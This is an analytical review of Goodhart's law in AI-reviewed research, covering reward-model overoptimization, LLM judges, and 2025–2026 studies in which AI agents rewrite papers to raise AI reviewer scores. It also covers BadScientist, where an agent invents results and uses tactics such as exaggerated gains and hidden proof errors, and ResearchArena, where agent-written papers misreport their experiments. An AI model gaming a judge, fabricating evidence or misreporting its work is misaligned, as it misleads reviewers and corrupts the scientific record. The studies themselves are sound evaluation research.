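Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds.

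In the regressional kind, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The first two rows of the table are examples, and Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It suggests that this kind is the easiest to overcome because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. In the model, the correction is to multiply each score by b. A team that knows b can predict that its winning draft, which scored 3.55, has a quality of only about 1.77. But the same draft still wins, because every score shrinks by the same factor.

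Extremal effects appear when selection pushes papers into a range where a previously reliable relationship no longer holds. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) studied 984 submissions to the reviewing system for the main language-processing conferences. Accepted papers clustered around 7,500 words, while rejected ones ranged almost evenly from 4,000 to 9,000 and were much shorter on average. A judge that had learned to associate length with quality would be roughly right about papers like these. But a pipeline that kept its highest-scoring drafts could end up with much longer papers, padded with near-duplicate ablation studies, where extra length no longer means extra work.

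In the causal case, the optimizer changes the proxy directly, which breaks its link to the goal. Long papers are probably better partly because more work produces both length and quality. A revision loop that pads a thin paper adds the length without the work. This is a problem even at ordinary lengths, since a padded paper of 7,500 words is as misleading as one of 12,000.

The adversarial kind involves someone with different goals. Suppose an author knows which AI reviewer a conference uses, writes fifty drafts and submits the one it scores highest. The conference then selects on a score that the author has already selected on, so a high score is less informative than it would be for an ordinary submission.

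### Overoptimization curves

Researchers first measured these effects carefully on reward models, which are trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score a chatbot's output. Developers then optimize the chatbot against those scores. Collecting enough human ratings to map the whole process was too expensive for Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices, optimized answers against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

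They plotted the gold score against a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so d is about 1.9 at n = 100 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The gold score R, relative to the starting point, followed two formulas:

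Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot itself on the proxy's scores. In both formulas, α sets how quickly real quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly that rise later reverses. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, picking the answer with the highest proxy score from 100 gives a gold score of 1.18. The gold score peaks at 1.25 when picking from about 1,400 answers and falls to 1.16 when picking from 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

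If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, as in the first two rows of the table. It eventually fell, so Gao and colleagues concluded that other effects were involved. They attribute most of the fall to extremal effects, which arose as answers moved away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data improved gold scores and reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

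Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models, which they considered too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger systems. Their gold standard was also a model. A research pipeline would have its own α and β, and nobody has published such a curve for papers graded by experts who could inspect the code.

### Rare, large errors

The size of a judge's worst mistakes also matters. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a proxy score as true value plus error and examines what happens to true value as the score required for selection rises. If the error is independent of value and has a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare, true value rises without limit, provided it has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy enough tail, true value falls back to the average of an unselected candidate.

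A paper's score can be treated as the sum of two independent quantities, its true value and the judge's error. If the error has a heavy tail and the value does not, an extremely high score most likely comes from a huge error added to an ordinary value. The highest-scoring paper is therefore likely to be the one the judge overrated most.

Writing more drafts can make the selected paper worse. In the example from the table's first row, suppose that 2% of drafts also contain a claim that fools the judge into scoring them above every honest draft. A batch of 10 has an 18% chance of including at least one such draft, and the winner's expected quality is 0.90. In a batch of 100, the chance rises to 87% and the expected quality falls to 0.56. With thousands of drafts, quality would recover, because the judge would have many fooling drafts to choose between. It would not recover if the judge's errors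 had a heavy tail, because a large enough batch would always contain an even bigger error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that optimizing a measure too much can be either useless, which they call the weak law, or harmful, which they call the strong law. Which one happens depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal.

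Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and found that the scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. One test of the medium-sized model, on random text, was ambiguous. Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality can't produce the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

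They also show that even slight dependence between a judge's errors and a paper's quality can cause this problem. A judge might score excellent and terrible papers perfectly but be erratic about middling ones, sometimes far too generous and sometimes far too harsh. If its errors average zero at every level of quality, a developer who checks only for average bias will find none. But as the score threshold rises, the papers that clear it are increasingly middling ones the judge overrated, because papers good enough to deserve such high scores are rarer than large errors on middling papers.

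### Choosing within a batch

Work from 2025 and 2026 has turned to language models prompted to act as judges, which is how most AI reviewers work. Its most useful finding for pipelines is about which correlation matters. In the model above, the share of the possible gain that selection captures equals the correlation between Q and S within the batch. In the first row, that share is 1.77/2.51, or 71%.

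Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall figure is higher because it includes agreement about which prompts get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest captured 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have achieved. The normal model predicts 27%, and ties probably explain part of the gap, since GPT-5 scored both answers the same in two thirds of the pairs.

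AI reviewers face the same problem. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer's correlation of 0.42 comes from submissions by different authors on different subjects, and it would probably be lower if a pipeline used the reviewer to choose among drafts on one topic. Hatzel and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's overall scores correlated with human ones at 0.38 across all 984 papers, but at only 0.32 among accepted papers and 0.27 among rejected ones, even with the best prompt for each group.

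Asking the judge to compare candidates may help. In a test on 7,000 pairs, Landesberg raised the captured share from 21% to 61% by having GPT-5 pick between two answers instead of scoring each separately. The pairs included 500 easy ones, and the gain was less consistent with four candidates. Still, the result supports using tournaments like Project APE's rather than scores from 1 to 10.

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied a revision loop on a task where a program could compute the right answer. A language model converted pictures of tables into code, a judge listed errors, and the model revised its output seven times. Accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and barely changed on 272 tables from varied documents. The loop produced better versions along the way, but no method of choosing a version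 by the judge's scores reliably beat random choice on both sets, however it broke ties.

Accuracy on the financial tables fell by the same amount when Kim repeated the loop with only a general instruction to improve the table, so the judge's comments didn't cause the decline. The model seems to have broken parts that were already right, and the judge didn't detect the errors. A paper has many more parts to break than a table, although a rewrite can't damage the experiments if it leaves them alone.

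Developers who try to improve the judge are also optimizing against a limited sample. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of tuning a judge of code quality against 54 repositories that experts had labelled. Stricter score definitions, caps on scores and instructions to double-check did not raise agreement past a ceiling. Making the model write its reasons before its score did, and exact agreement rose by 9.3 points to about 52%. The tuning had also fitted the judge to the ten calibration cases rather than to expert opinion in general. The developers found that a system optimizing against such a judge moves towards the cases where judge and experts disagree, because it can gain points most easily there.

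For judges trained on comparisons, a theory now connects the amount of training data to the useful amount of selection. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed quality, as in the simple model. Once K passes the logarithm, more selection can't raise the ceiling, so a pipeline should increase n only roughly in proportion to the relevant comparisons behind its judge. More data also helps slowly. Going from a thousand relevant comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by about 38%.

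Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The peak gain grew with the square root of log M, as predicted, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for their smallest judges. The theory applies most directly to a trained reviewer such as CycleReviewer, because a prompted reviewer has no count of comparisons to put into the formula.

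### When selection helps

There is a good case that choosing by score usually improves papers, because authors who write clearly often think clearly, and the patience that produces a readable methods section also produces careful controls. If quality and persuasiveness have a correlation of +0.6 and persuasiveness varies twice as much, the highest-scoring of 100 drafts has a quality of 2.03, compared with 1.12 if the two are independent. If they vary equally at the same correlation, its quality is 2.24, close to the 2.51 that a perfect judge would achieve.

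In Gao and colleagues' experiments, real quality rose at first and declined only after heavy optimization. AI reviewers' scores are also informative about human-written papers. Hatzel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between GPT-5.4's scores and human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.26 between two human reviewers of the same paper, although their method favours the model by comparing its score with the closest human review.

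Clear writing is weaker evidence of careful work when a pipeline wrote the paper than when a person did. Human authors differ in skill and time, which affect both the writing and the research, so better-written papers tend to be more careful. One pipeline writing a hundred drafts has the same skill every time, and a language model can write fluently about a broken experiment. The drafts differ mostly in luck, the idea, and how the pipeline used its budget on each one. Fluency may still be some evidence of careful work, because coherent results are easier to write up, but I expect the correlation to be closer to zero than among human papers.

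Picking the highest-scoring paper makes correctness worse only under the special conditions in the formula or when some drafts can fool the judge badly, and nothing published so far shows that either is common in research pipelines. It is much more likely that correctness improves, but by less than the score does. Picking the best of ten drafts with different ideas and experiments probably improves the result somewhat, while picking the best of a hundred write-ups of one experiment mostly selects for better writing.

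### What would have to be measured

The quantity to estimate is b, or the correlation behind it, within the batches that a pipeline chooses from. A team could take a random sample of drafts from each batch, ask experts to rate them blind with access to the code and data, and fit a line relating those ratings to the AI reviewer's scores. The experts need the code because a persuasive manuscript can also mislead people. If the true correlation were 0.27, as in Landesberg's data, a study would need about 105 drafts for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from zero at the usual 5% level, assuming the experts' ratings contained no error. With one expert per draft, as noisy as the ICLR referees discussed earlier, it would need about 260.

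Separating a paper's quality from its persuasiveness requires an experiment, such as revising only the presentation and measuring how much the score changes. Hatzel and colleagues found that automated revision raised the scores of 36% of their papers.

A random sample of drafts would contain few of the judge's worst mistakes, so experts should also rate the winners of batches of different sizes. If the winners of batches of 10 were better than single random drafts, but the winners of batches of 100 were worse than the winners of 10, then picking from 100 drafts would be overoptimizing for that judge. The team would do better to write fewer drafts and spend the money on checking them.

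## How far does a score rise when only the presentation changes?

In the model S = Q + P, a presentation-only revision changes a paper's persuasiveness P but not its quality Q, so any rise in an AI reviewer's score measures the increase in P. Four studies from 2026 ran versions of this experiment, though not all kept Q fixed. None relied on hidden instructions to AI reviewers, which some authors have placed in manuscripts and most conferences forbid.

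### Eight rounds of revision against the reviewer

Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, collected more than 500 preprints, mostly in machine learning, that no conference or journal had published. They kept only papers with middling AI review scores. They let an AI agent rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the method and the analysis of results as long as the facts stayed the same. The agent could not change data, figures, equations or numerical results.

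The reviewer model first reviewed the original paper three times under ICLR's guidelines. The agent read these reviews, chose from more than 20 kinds of edit, revised the paper and requested three new reviews. Another model compared the old reviews with the new ones, and the agent kept the new version only if the reviews had become clearly more favourable. It could repeat this for up to eight rounds. ARIS's revision loop is similar but can also run new experiments.

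| Reviewer | Original score | Revised score | Gain | Papers gaining at least one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |
| Average | | | 1.21 | 75.1% |

The reviewers could give only a 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, so each step up the scale adds one or two points. A 6 is the lowest score above the acceptance threshold. The average final score was just under 6 from the two Claude reviewers and just over 6 from GPT-5-mini.

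In the same study, Yang and colleagues also ran the three reviewers on 64 ICLR papers with known decisions, which helps to show how large these gains are. On average, accepted papers scored 0.94 points higher than rejected ones with either Claude model, and 1.17 points higher with GPT-5-mini. With the Claude reviewers, rewriting a paper raised its score by more than the average gap between rejected and accepted papers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers differ and the models may have seen the ICLR papers in training.

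Chance explains little of the gain. Repeated reviews of the same paper had a standard deviation between 0.10 and 0.28 points, depending on the reviewer model. If the reported scores came from the same reviews the agent used to choose a version, picking the best of eight would add about 0.2 points by luck with the noisiest reviewer and less with the others.

On a subset of the papers, the study compared its system with simpler methods:

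| Method | Gain with Sonnet 4 | Gain with Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| An ordinary revising agent, eight rounds | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| The full system | 1.53 | 1.02 |

The ordinary agent used a fixed set of common edits, with no instruction to exploit the reviewer and no rule for discarding bad versions. It still achieved more than half of the full system's gain. A pipeline that revises its drafts in response to reviews could therefore inflate its scores substantially without anyone intending it.

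### Winning praise and removing criticism

The comparison model also rated how the praise and criticism in the reviews changed after each round. Praise became stronger in 86.1% of rounds, while criticism became milder in 68.4% and harsher in 31.6%. In 18.4% of rounds, praise became stronger even as criticism became harsher. Extra praise could outweigh extra criticism in the score, since criticism was harsher in 15.8% of the rounds in which the overall score rose.

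Yang and colleagues summarize this by saying that AI reviewers are easier to impress than to convince. A likely reason is that reviewers can base praise on the paper's description of itself, which the agent could rewrite, while their criticisms often concern things the agent couldn't change, such as a missing experiment. Discussing a weakness at greater length may also draw the reviewer's attention to it. Papers with concrete gaps in their experiments made most of their gains in the first few rounds and levelled off at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5, so the reviewers evidently still gave some weight to the evidence.

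These percentages depend on the comparison model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers. Yang and colleagues checked it on pairs of human reviews with very different ratings, and it identified the more positive review at least 85% of the time. Most rounds of revision probably produced subtler differences than those pairs, so it could be less accurate on them.

### Reframing and polishing

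Across all rounds, the agent kept 30.8% of the new versions. It kept 49.3% of those that repositioned the paper against earlier research and 44.9% of those that expanded the discussion of existing results. The rates for surface changes were slightly below the overall rate, at 29.8% for table formatting and 27.8% for polishing sentences.

The agent chose its edits in response to the reviews and usually made several at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of any one edit. For example, complaints about novelty may be easier to answer than the complaints that led the agent to reformat a table. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign one kind of edit to each paper.

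One paper in the study proposed a measure of how well a method preserves the structure of complex data when simplifying it, and tested the measure on two datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first gave the paper a 3 and listed six weaknesses, including the small number of datasets. After a revision that reframed the work, the score rose to 6, three weaknesses disappeared from the review, and the other three became milder. The paper still had two datasets but now described them as complementary, and the reviewer repeated that description as a strength. The reviewer also raised its mark for the paper's contribution from 2 to 3 out of 4.

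In this case the reviewer treated an explanation of a gap as though it had partly filled it. People sometimes do the same, and a good explanation can be a legitimate answer to a criticism, since an author may have had sound reasons for leaving out an experiment. But here the agent wrote the reasons after reading the criticism, and the reviewer couldn't tell this from the manuscript.

### Rewriting only the abstract

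Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed much less of each paper, rewriting only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a conference paper's text. Their main sample was 80 rejected submissions, half human-written papers from ICLR 2025 and half AI-generated papers from Agents4Science.

The researchers tried three approaches. One restated the abstract with the same meaning, another wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the last strengthened the claims. In most runs, a model proposed four versions in each of five rounds, and the reviewer's average score over six reviews determined which version to develop further. They then collected eight reviews of the original and eight of the final version. They counted a success only if the average score rose and the rise was statistically significant at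 the 5% level.

With the best of the three approaches for each paper, about 38% of the papers met this standard. These papers gained an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. If the papers for which the rewriting failed didn't change on average, the average gain over the whole sample would be between about 0.3 and 0.5 points, well below the gains from revising whole papers.

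Without the significance test, the success rate was above 60%, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because at least one of the three rewrites could beat the original by luck alone up to three quarters of the time. With the test, luck alone could produce a success for at most about 15% of papers, so the 38% success rate is much better evidence.

More than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, with an original average below 4, gained significantly, by at least 1.25 points on average, compared with fewer than 30% of borderline papers, which gained around 0.75. This may be because low-scoring papers have more room to rise, or because the gaps in ICLR's scale are wider at the bottom. Either way, a pipeline that uses a cut-off to remove its worst drafts can't assume that an optimized draft above the cut-off was ever better than the drafts it removed.

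The effect was weaker on 20 published medical papers from *Nature Communications*, which the AI reviewers judged by a journal's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash gave significantly higher scores to four of them (20%) and GPT-5.4 Mini to one (5%). The abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text, which may have limited the effect, but these papers had also already passed peer review.

Some of the rewritten abstracts also raised scores from larger models that had not been used in the rewriting. The success rate fell when Li and colleagues replaced the smaller reviewers with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the successful papers gained about as much as before. The four studies tested no newer reviewers, so it is unclear how easily presentation can raise scores from GPT-6 Astra, ARIS's current reviewer.

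Optimizing an abstract took about five minutes and cost about a dollar. The researchers then spent about 17 times as much on one paper that had resisted the standard procedure, and its score rose by about another point. One paper can't establish a trend, but the result fits the earlier point that a longer search has more chances to find a judge's weak spots.

### One rewrite and ten rewrites

In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper's full text and an AI review of it, and asked for an improved paper in a single pass, at a cost of about 25 cents. They call this "paper laundering". They tested it on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions under 24 conditions, which combined four sets of instructions, two writing models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5).

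Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across all conditions, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. GPT-5.4 was the more effective writer for every reviewer. The rewritten papers also became more alike, with the average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rising by 6.5%. A pipeline that rewrites all its drafts this way would make them less varied, so choosing among them would be less useful.

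This experiment didn't hold the science strictly fixed. The writer had instructions to address every weakness and add missing content, although it could run no experiments. Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers that had gained at least one point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but the writer had added a section of invented accuracy figures to one paper and a new theorem, with no supporting proof in the original, to another. The 0.45 therefore includes some reward for made-up content as well as for presentation.

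Hatzel and colleagues tried to separate the two on their 984 language-processing submissions. Qwen3.6-35B both reviewed and edited the papers over ten rounds. In one setting it could make only surface edits. In another it received looser instructions based on those of Baumann and colleagues, without the parts that invited new content. The most permissive setting also allowed fabricated evidence. As a control, they had Qwen review the unedited papers again.

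| Setting | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, reviewed again | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Looser instructions | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Surface edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

After surface edits, 36% of the papers received a higher score, but the control shows that more than a quarter would have received one from another review with no edits, so the editing added about nine percentage points. The improvement was statistically clear but small, at 0.20 standard deviations over all papers and 0.32 among the rejected ones.

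Allowing the model to fabricate didn't raise scores more than surface editing did. The model mostly added detail to the methods and rarely invented results, possibly because of its safety training. The new details may also have contradicted other parts of the paper. So this experiment provides little evidence about how a reviewer would score a thoroughly invented paper.

Several differences could explain why ten rounds raised scores less here than eight rounds did for Yang and colleagues. The loop didn't use the score to decide which version to keep, so a bad edit could carry over into later rounds. The surface-only setting also ruled out much of the reframing that Yang and colleagues associated with higher scores. Qwen's scores for individual papers were noisy, which made them a less reliable guide for editing. If the first difference matters most, choosing which version to keep contributes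 more to a revision loop's gain than rewriting does.

### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written text?

In all four studies a language model did the rewriting, so some of the gain may come from reviewers favoring machine-written prose rather than from any particular framing. Yang and colleagues tested part of this by having each reviewer score papers that another model had revised using its own reviews. The table gives the average gain on a subset of papers.

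| Model that revised the paper | Reviewed by Sonnet 4 | Reviewed by Sonnet 4.5 | Reviewed by GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 2.27 | 1.07 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.93 | 1.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Scores rose for every combination of reviser and reviewer, but they rose more when both came from the same model family. Papers revised by a Claude model gained 1.62 points on average with the Claude reviewers and 0.60 with GPT-5-mini. Papers revised by GPT-5-mini gained 0.53 with the Claude reviewers and 0.80 with GPT-5-mini.

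This pattern could arise because a reviewer prefers prose like its own, or because the revision answers the complaints that the reviewer's model family tends to make. The same model wrote both the revision and the reviews that guided it. The same team's single rewrites suggest that a reviewer's preference for its own prose matters less. The writer and reviewer were the same model there too, but scores rose by only 0.25 to 0.33 points, about a quarter of the full system's gain.

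Baumann and colleagues also found larger gains with GPT reviewers than with Claude reviewers, which they attribute to self-preference. But both of their writers were GPT models, so the result could also mean that GPT reviewers are easier to sway in general. Adding a Claude writer would have separated the two explanations.

A related dispute is whether AI reviewers score AI-written papers higher than human-written ones in ordinary reviewing. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated several rounds of writing, review and revision, and its AI reviewers gave AI-written papers markedly higher scores. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined real conference reviews and reached a different conclusion. Reviews written with AI help at first seemed kinder to papers written with AI help. After the study adjusted for paper quality, most of the apparent favouritism turned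 out to be leniency towards weak papers in general, which were more often written with AI help.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the reviews in the conference data were written by people who used AI for part of the work, whereas the simulation left the scoring to the AI reviewer. The adjustment for quality also relies on human judgements, which are noisy. But the conference analysis is a good reason not to infer favouritism from a raw difference in scores, because AI-written and human-written papers differ in much more than their prose.

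In the experiment on abstracts, rewriting succeeded more often on human-written papers than on AI-generated ones, as we'd expect if AI-generated papers already had the style that AI reviewers like. When the rewriting strengthened the claims instead, it succeeded more often on the clearly rejected AI-generated papers. Both differences are weak evidence, because the two kinds of paper came from different conferences and one group had only about 12 cases.

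The dispute over favouritism matters less for a pipeline than the gains from optimization. When one pipeline writes every draft, a uniform bonus for machine-written prose raises all the scores equally and doesn't affect which draft wins. The bonus would matter in comparisons between the pipeline's average score and that of human papers, which CycleResearcher and ScientistTwo both make.

### Does a clearer paper deserve the higher score?

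One objection to all these experiments is that good presentation is part of a good paper. Conference review forms ask referees to score it, and a referee who understands the method better may rightly judge it sounder. If the revised papers were clearer, some of the increase in their scores would be fair.

Li and colleagues have the most direct evidence that this is not the full explanation. Their reviewers also scored soundness, contribution and presentation separately, and the soundness and contribution scores rose more than the presentation score. Only the abstract had changed, so the explanation of the method was the same, and reviewers had little new reason to think the experiments were sounder.

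Their other control is weaker. They measured how predictable the abstracts were to GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as a stand-in for fluency. Two of the approaches barely changed predictability, and the most successful one slightly reduced it. But predictable text isn't necessarily clear, and a precise technical sentence can be less predictable than a vague one. The most successful approach also asked the writer to improve clarity, so greater clarity may well have contributed to its gains. The approach that kept the meaning fixed has less of this problem, and it also raised scores.

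Yang and colleagues answer the objection mainly with their case study, in which the reviewer raised its assessment of the paper's contribution although the paper contributed nothing new. Polishing was also less strongly associated with success, which supports the same answer because polishing is the kind of edit most likely to make a paper easier to read without changing how it presents its importance.

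Three annotators compared 30 original papers with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the two had the same scientific content. Only 20 of the 30 pairs met the study's standard. The experimental setup scored 1.93 out of 2 for preservation and the method 1.87, but the conclusions and main claims scored only 0.97.

Yang and colleagues count a paper's conclusions as part of its presentation, so they see the result as support for their claim that the science stayed the same. But the annotators' scores can also mean that many revised papers drew different conclusions from the same evidence. The audit didn't record whether the new claims were stronger or weaker than the old ones. If they were stronger, the revised papers were arguably less accurate, and the higher scores were even less deserved than if only the presentation had changed. If the agent instead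 toned down exaggerated claims, which was one of its permitted edits, some of the papers improved.

None of the four studies asked human referees to score the revised papers. *APRES* (2026) comes closer, although its target was different. It searches for criteria that predict how often a paper will be cited, then revises the text to better meet them while trying to leave the scientific content alone. Human experts usually preferred the revised papers to the originals, so it would be wrong to treat every gain from presentation as manipulation.

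A preference between two versions still doesn't show that experts would think better of the science. They could find the revised paper easier to read and give both versions the same mark for soundness. To test the objection, researchers would have to give each version to different referees, unaware of the other version, and compare the increase in their scores with the increase in the AI reviewer's. If human scores for soundness rose by as much, the AI reviewer would be responding to writing much as people do. If they rose less, the difference would be the part of the gain that comes from the AI reviewer's own errors.

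## What turns up when the experiments behind the papers are checked?

The rewriting experiments changed how papers described their evidence but left the evidence mostly unchanged. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested papers with no evidence at all. Its writing agent, built on GPT-5, takes a topic, invents experimental results, draws figures from them and writes a complete paper without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) each review the paper once, and their average overall score determines whether it is accepted.

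The agent used five tactics, separately and all together:

| Tactic | Accepted at 7 or above | Accepted at 6.67 or above | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim huge gains over the best existing method | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compare only with flattering baselines | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Add precise p-values, error bars and promised code links | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
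| Perfect the cross-references, terminology and typography | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Include a proof with a hidden mistake | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

Jiang and colleagues set both thresholds using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. A cut-off of 7 brings the panel's acceptance rate as close as possible to the conference's own 32%. The looser cut-off is the lowest score at or above which real papers had at least a 50% chance of acceptance. Since each reviewer gives a whole number, one extra point from one reviewer is enough to move a paper from the looser cut-off to the stricter one.

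The widely quoted 82% pass rate is for one tactic, exaggerating gains, at the looser cut-off. At the stricter cut-off, 67% of those papers passed, about twice the rate for genuine submissions. The writing agent had no information about the reviewers and got no feedback from them, so it achieved these rates without being optimized against them.

### Raising an alarm and accepting anyway

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 read every review and record whether it raised an integrity concern. When the papers claimed huge gains, o3 raised such a concern about 38% of them, but gave a third of those it flagged a score high enough for acceptance. Across the six conditions, o3 gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged. For o4-mini, the share reached 100% in three conditions, but these figures come from only a few papers because o4-mini rarely raised concerns.

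A reviewer can do this because nothing in the process requires the score to reflect the comments. The model writes both in one response, and it can list a suspicion that the data are invented as just one weakness, outweighed by clear writing and impressive results. A human editor who read the same sentence would probably ask for the data. Averaging the scores weakens the warning further. If o3 is suspicious and gives a 5 while the other two reviewers notice nothing and give 8s, the paper averages 7 and passes.

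More reviewers would not necessarily help. Jiang and colleagues prove that with M independent reviewers, the chance that the panel's decision differs from the one its long-run average score would give is at most

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

where γ is the distance between that long-run average and the threshold, σ² is the variance of one review, and b − a is the width of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, with σ = 1 and γ = 1, the bound for thirty reviewers is about 2%. The guarantee concerns the panel's consistency, though, and not whether it is right. If a fabricated paper's long-run average is a point above the threshold, the thirty reviewers will accept it about 98% of the time or more.

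Jiang and colleagues tried two countermeasures on 50 real ICLR submissions and 50 fabricated papers. One required the reviewer to add a verdict on fabrication to its ordinary review and support it with quotations. The share of papers flagged with an integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptances at the stricter cut-off also rose, from 28% to 44%. If those rates cover the whole mixed set, some of the extra acceptances may have gone to genuine papers. Even so, a reviewer that flags many more papers for integrity concerns should not accept more of them overall.

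The other countermeasure dropped the review and had the model judge only whether the paper was fabricated. The best accuracy was 67%, compared with 50% for guessing on this set. It came from o3 with the combined prompt, which caught 82% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45% of the real ones. If 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated, a detector with these error rates would catch about 41 of them and flag about 427 real papers, so roughly 9% of the flagged papers would be fabricated. Newer models may well do better, but no reviewer can tell from a manuscript alone whether an experiment took place.

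### The 117 papers of ResearchArena

Most pipelines run experiments and leave code and logs that someone can compare with the paper. Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena to make that comparison. They gave three coding agents short written guidelines and a field of computer science, and each agent chose an idea, ran the experiments and wrote the paper by itself. Each agent produced 39 papers, three in each of 13 fields, at an average cost of about $9 a paper.

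Zhang and colleagues then judged each paper in three ways. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer scored only the manuscript. In an artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results files. Finally, two of the researchers examined each paper alongside its files and reviews to check whether the reported numbers matched the output and whether the references were real.

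| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Three agents, with code and logs | 4.59 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Both results and set-up differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Any mismatch with the files | 72% | 13% | 100% |
| Faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too little experimental evidence | 26% | 41% | 82% |
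| Planned experiments missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Claude Code's average manuscript-only score was 5.45, just above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues estimated for an average human submission to ICLR 2025. They got the human figure by running the Stanford reviewer on 100 accepted and 100 rejected papers and weighting the results by the conference's acceptance rate. But they concluded that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. The artifact-aware panel's highest average for any paper was 6.0, and its guidelines set acceptance at 8.

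### Why a score of 5.45 says so little

The Stanford reviewer gave the accepted ICLR papers an average of 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points. The human referees' averages were 6.54 and 5.02, a gap of 1.52 points. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the Stanford reviewer would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one about 60% of the time, and the human average would do so about 91% of the time. Jiang and Ng reported 75% for the tool on their own test papers.

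Part of the human advantage exists because the referees' scores helped determine the decisions, so the gap would be smaller with a new set of referees.

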